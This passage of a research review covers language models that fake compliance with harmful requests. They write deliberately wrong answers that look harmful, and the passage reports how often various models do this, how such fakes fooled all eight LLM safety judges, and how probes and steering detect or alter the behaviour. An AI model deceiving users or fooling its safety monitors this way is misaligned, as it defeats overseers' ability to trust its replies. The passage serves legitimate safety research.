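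Many models faked compliance, but how often they did so varied widely, even between related models. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often faked it and Grok 3 did not, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Panfilov and colleagues could not find the cause. Written reasoning and preference training had no significant effect, general ability correlated only weakly with faking (0.21, not significant), and faking was unrelated to how often a model lied on MASK. The prompt described faking as an option and gave an example, so these results show how often models fake compliance when offered the option, not how often they would do so without the suggestion. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported replies in ordinary safety testing that only appeared to comply.

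The fakes are hard to detect from the text. In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told models to write fake answers and tested them on eight judges that researchers use to identify harmful replies. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every judge.

Probes seemed to do much better, flagging at least 99.6% of the fake answers and no more than 4.8% of ordinary replies in three models with 32 billion weights. But only the fake answers followed a prompt to deceive, so the probes could have been detecting the prompt. They were also very similar to the probe whose score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when von Klinski and colleagues used the same persona prompt for both kinds of answer.

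A second test avoided this problem. Panfilov and colleagues took school mathematics problems that other researchers had reworded to have harmful subjects, and gave the models one prompt telling them to answer harmful questions dishonestly. They then compared correct answers with wrong answers to problems the model could normally solve. The probe's F1 score was 0.96 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for Qwen3-32B, but only 0.08 for Qwen3-4B. The probe could not have achieved those high scores by confusing compliance with honesty, because the wrong answers were the ones that followed the prompt. In QwQ, the probe's direction also affects dishonesty, since steering the model along it could lower the share of wrong answers to 5% or raise it to 96%.

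Fake answers complicate any measurement of refusal because the model neither refuses nor gives the user the harmful help, and a judge may still count its reply as unsafe. Some of the apparent compliance under persona prompts and steering could be fake, since most of those studies used judges that read only the text. Zhong and Li saw a warning sign of this when judges labelled nearly all of a steered model's replies harmful, although the replies contained almost no harmful information.

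A fake answer is harmless without being a refusal, like the redirected answers Lu and colleagues got by steering towards the default assistant. But a model that gives a fake answer gives up honesty to stay harmless, so the assistant's traits do not always occur together.

These models can evidently write convincing falsehoods, so a lack of skill is less likely to be the only reason they play villains poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every judge with its fake answers, yet Yi and colleagues found that it played villains much less faithfully than paragons. However, inventing plausible chemistry and manipulating a widower over the course of a scene are different skills, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.
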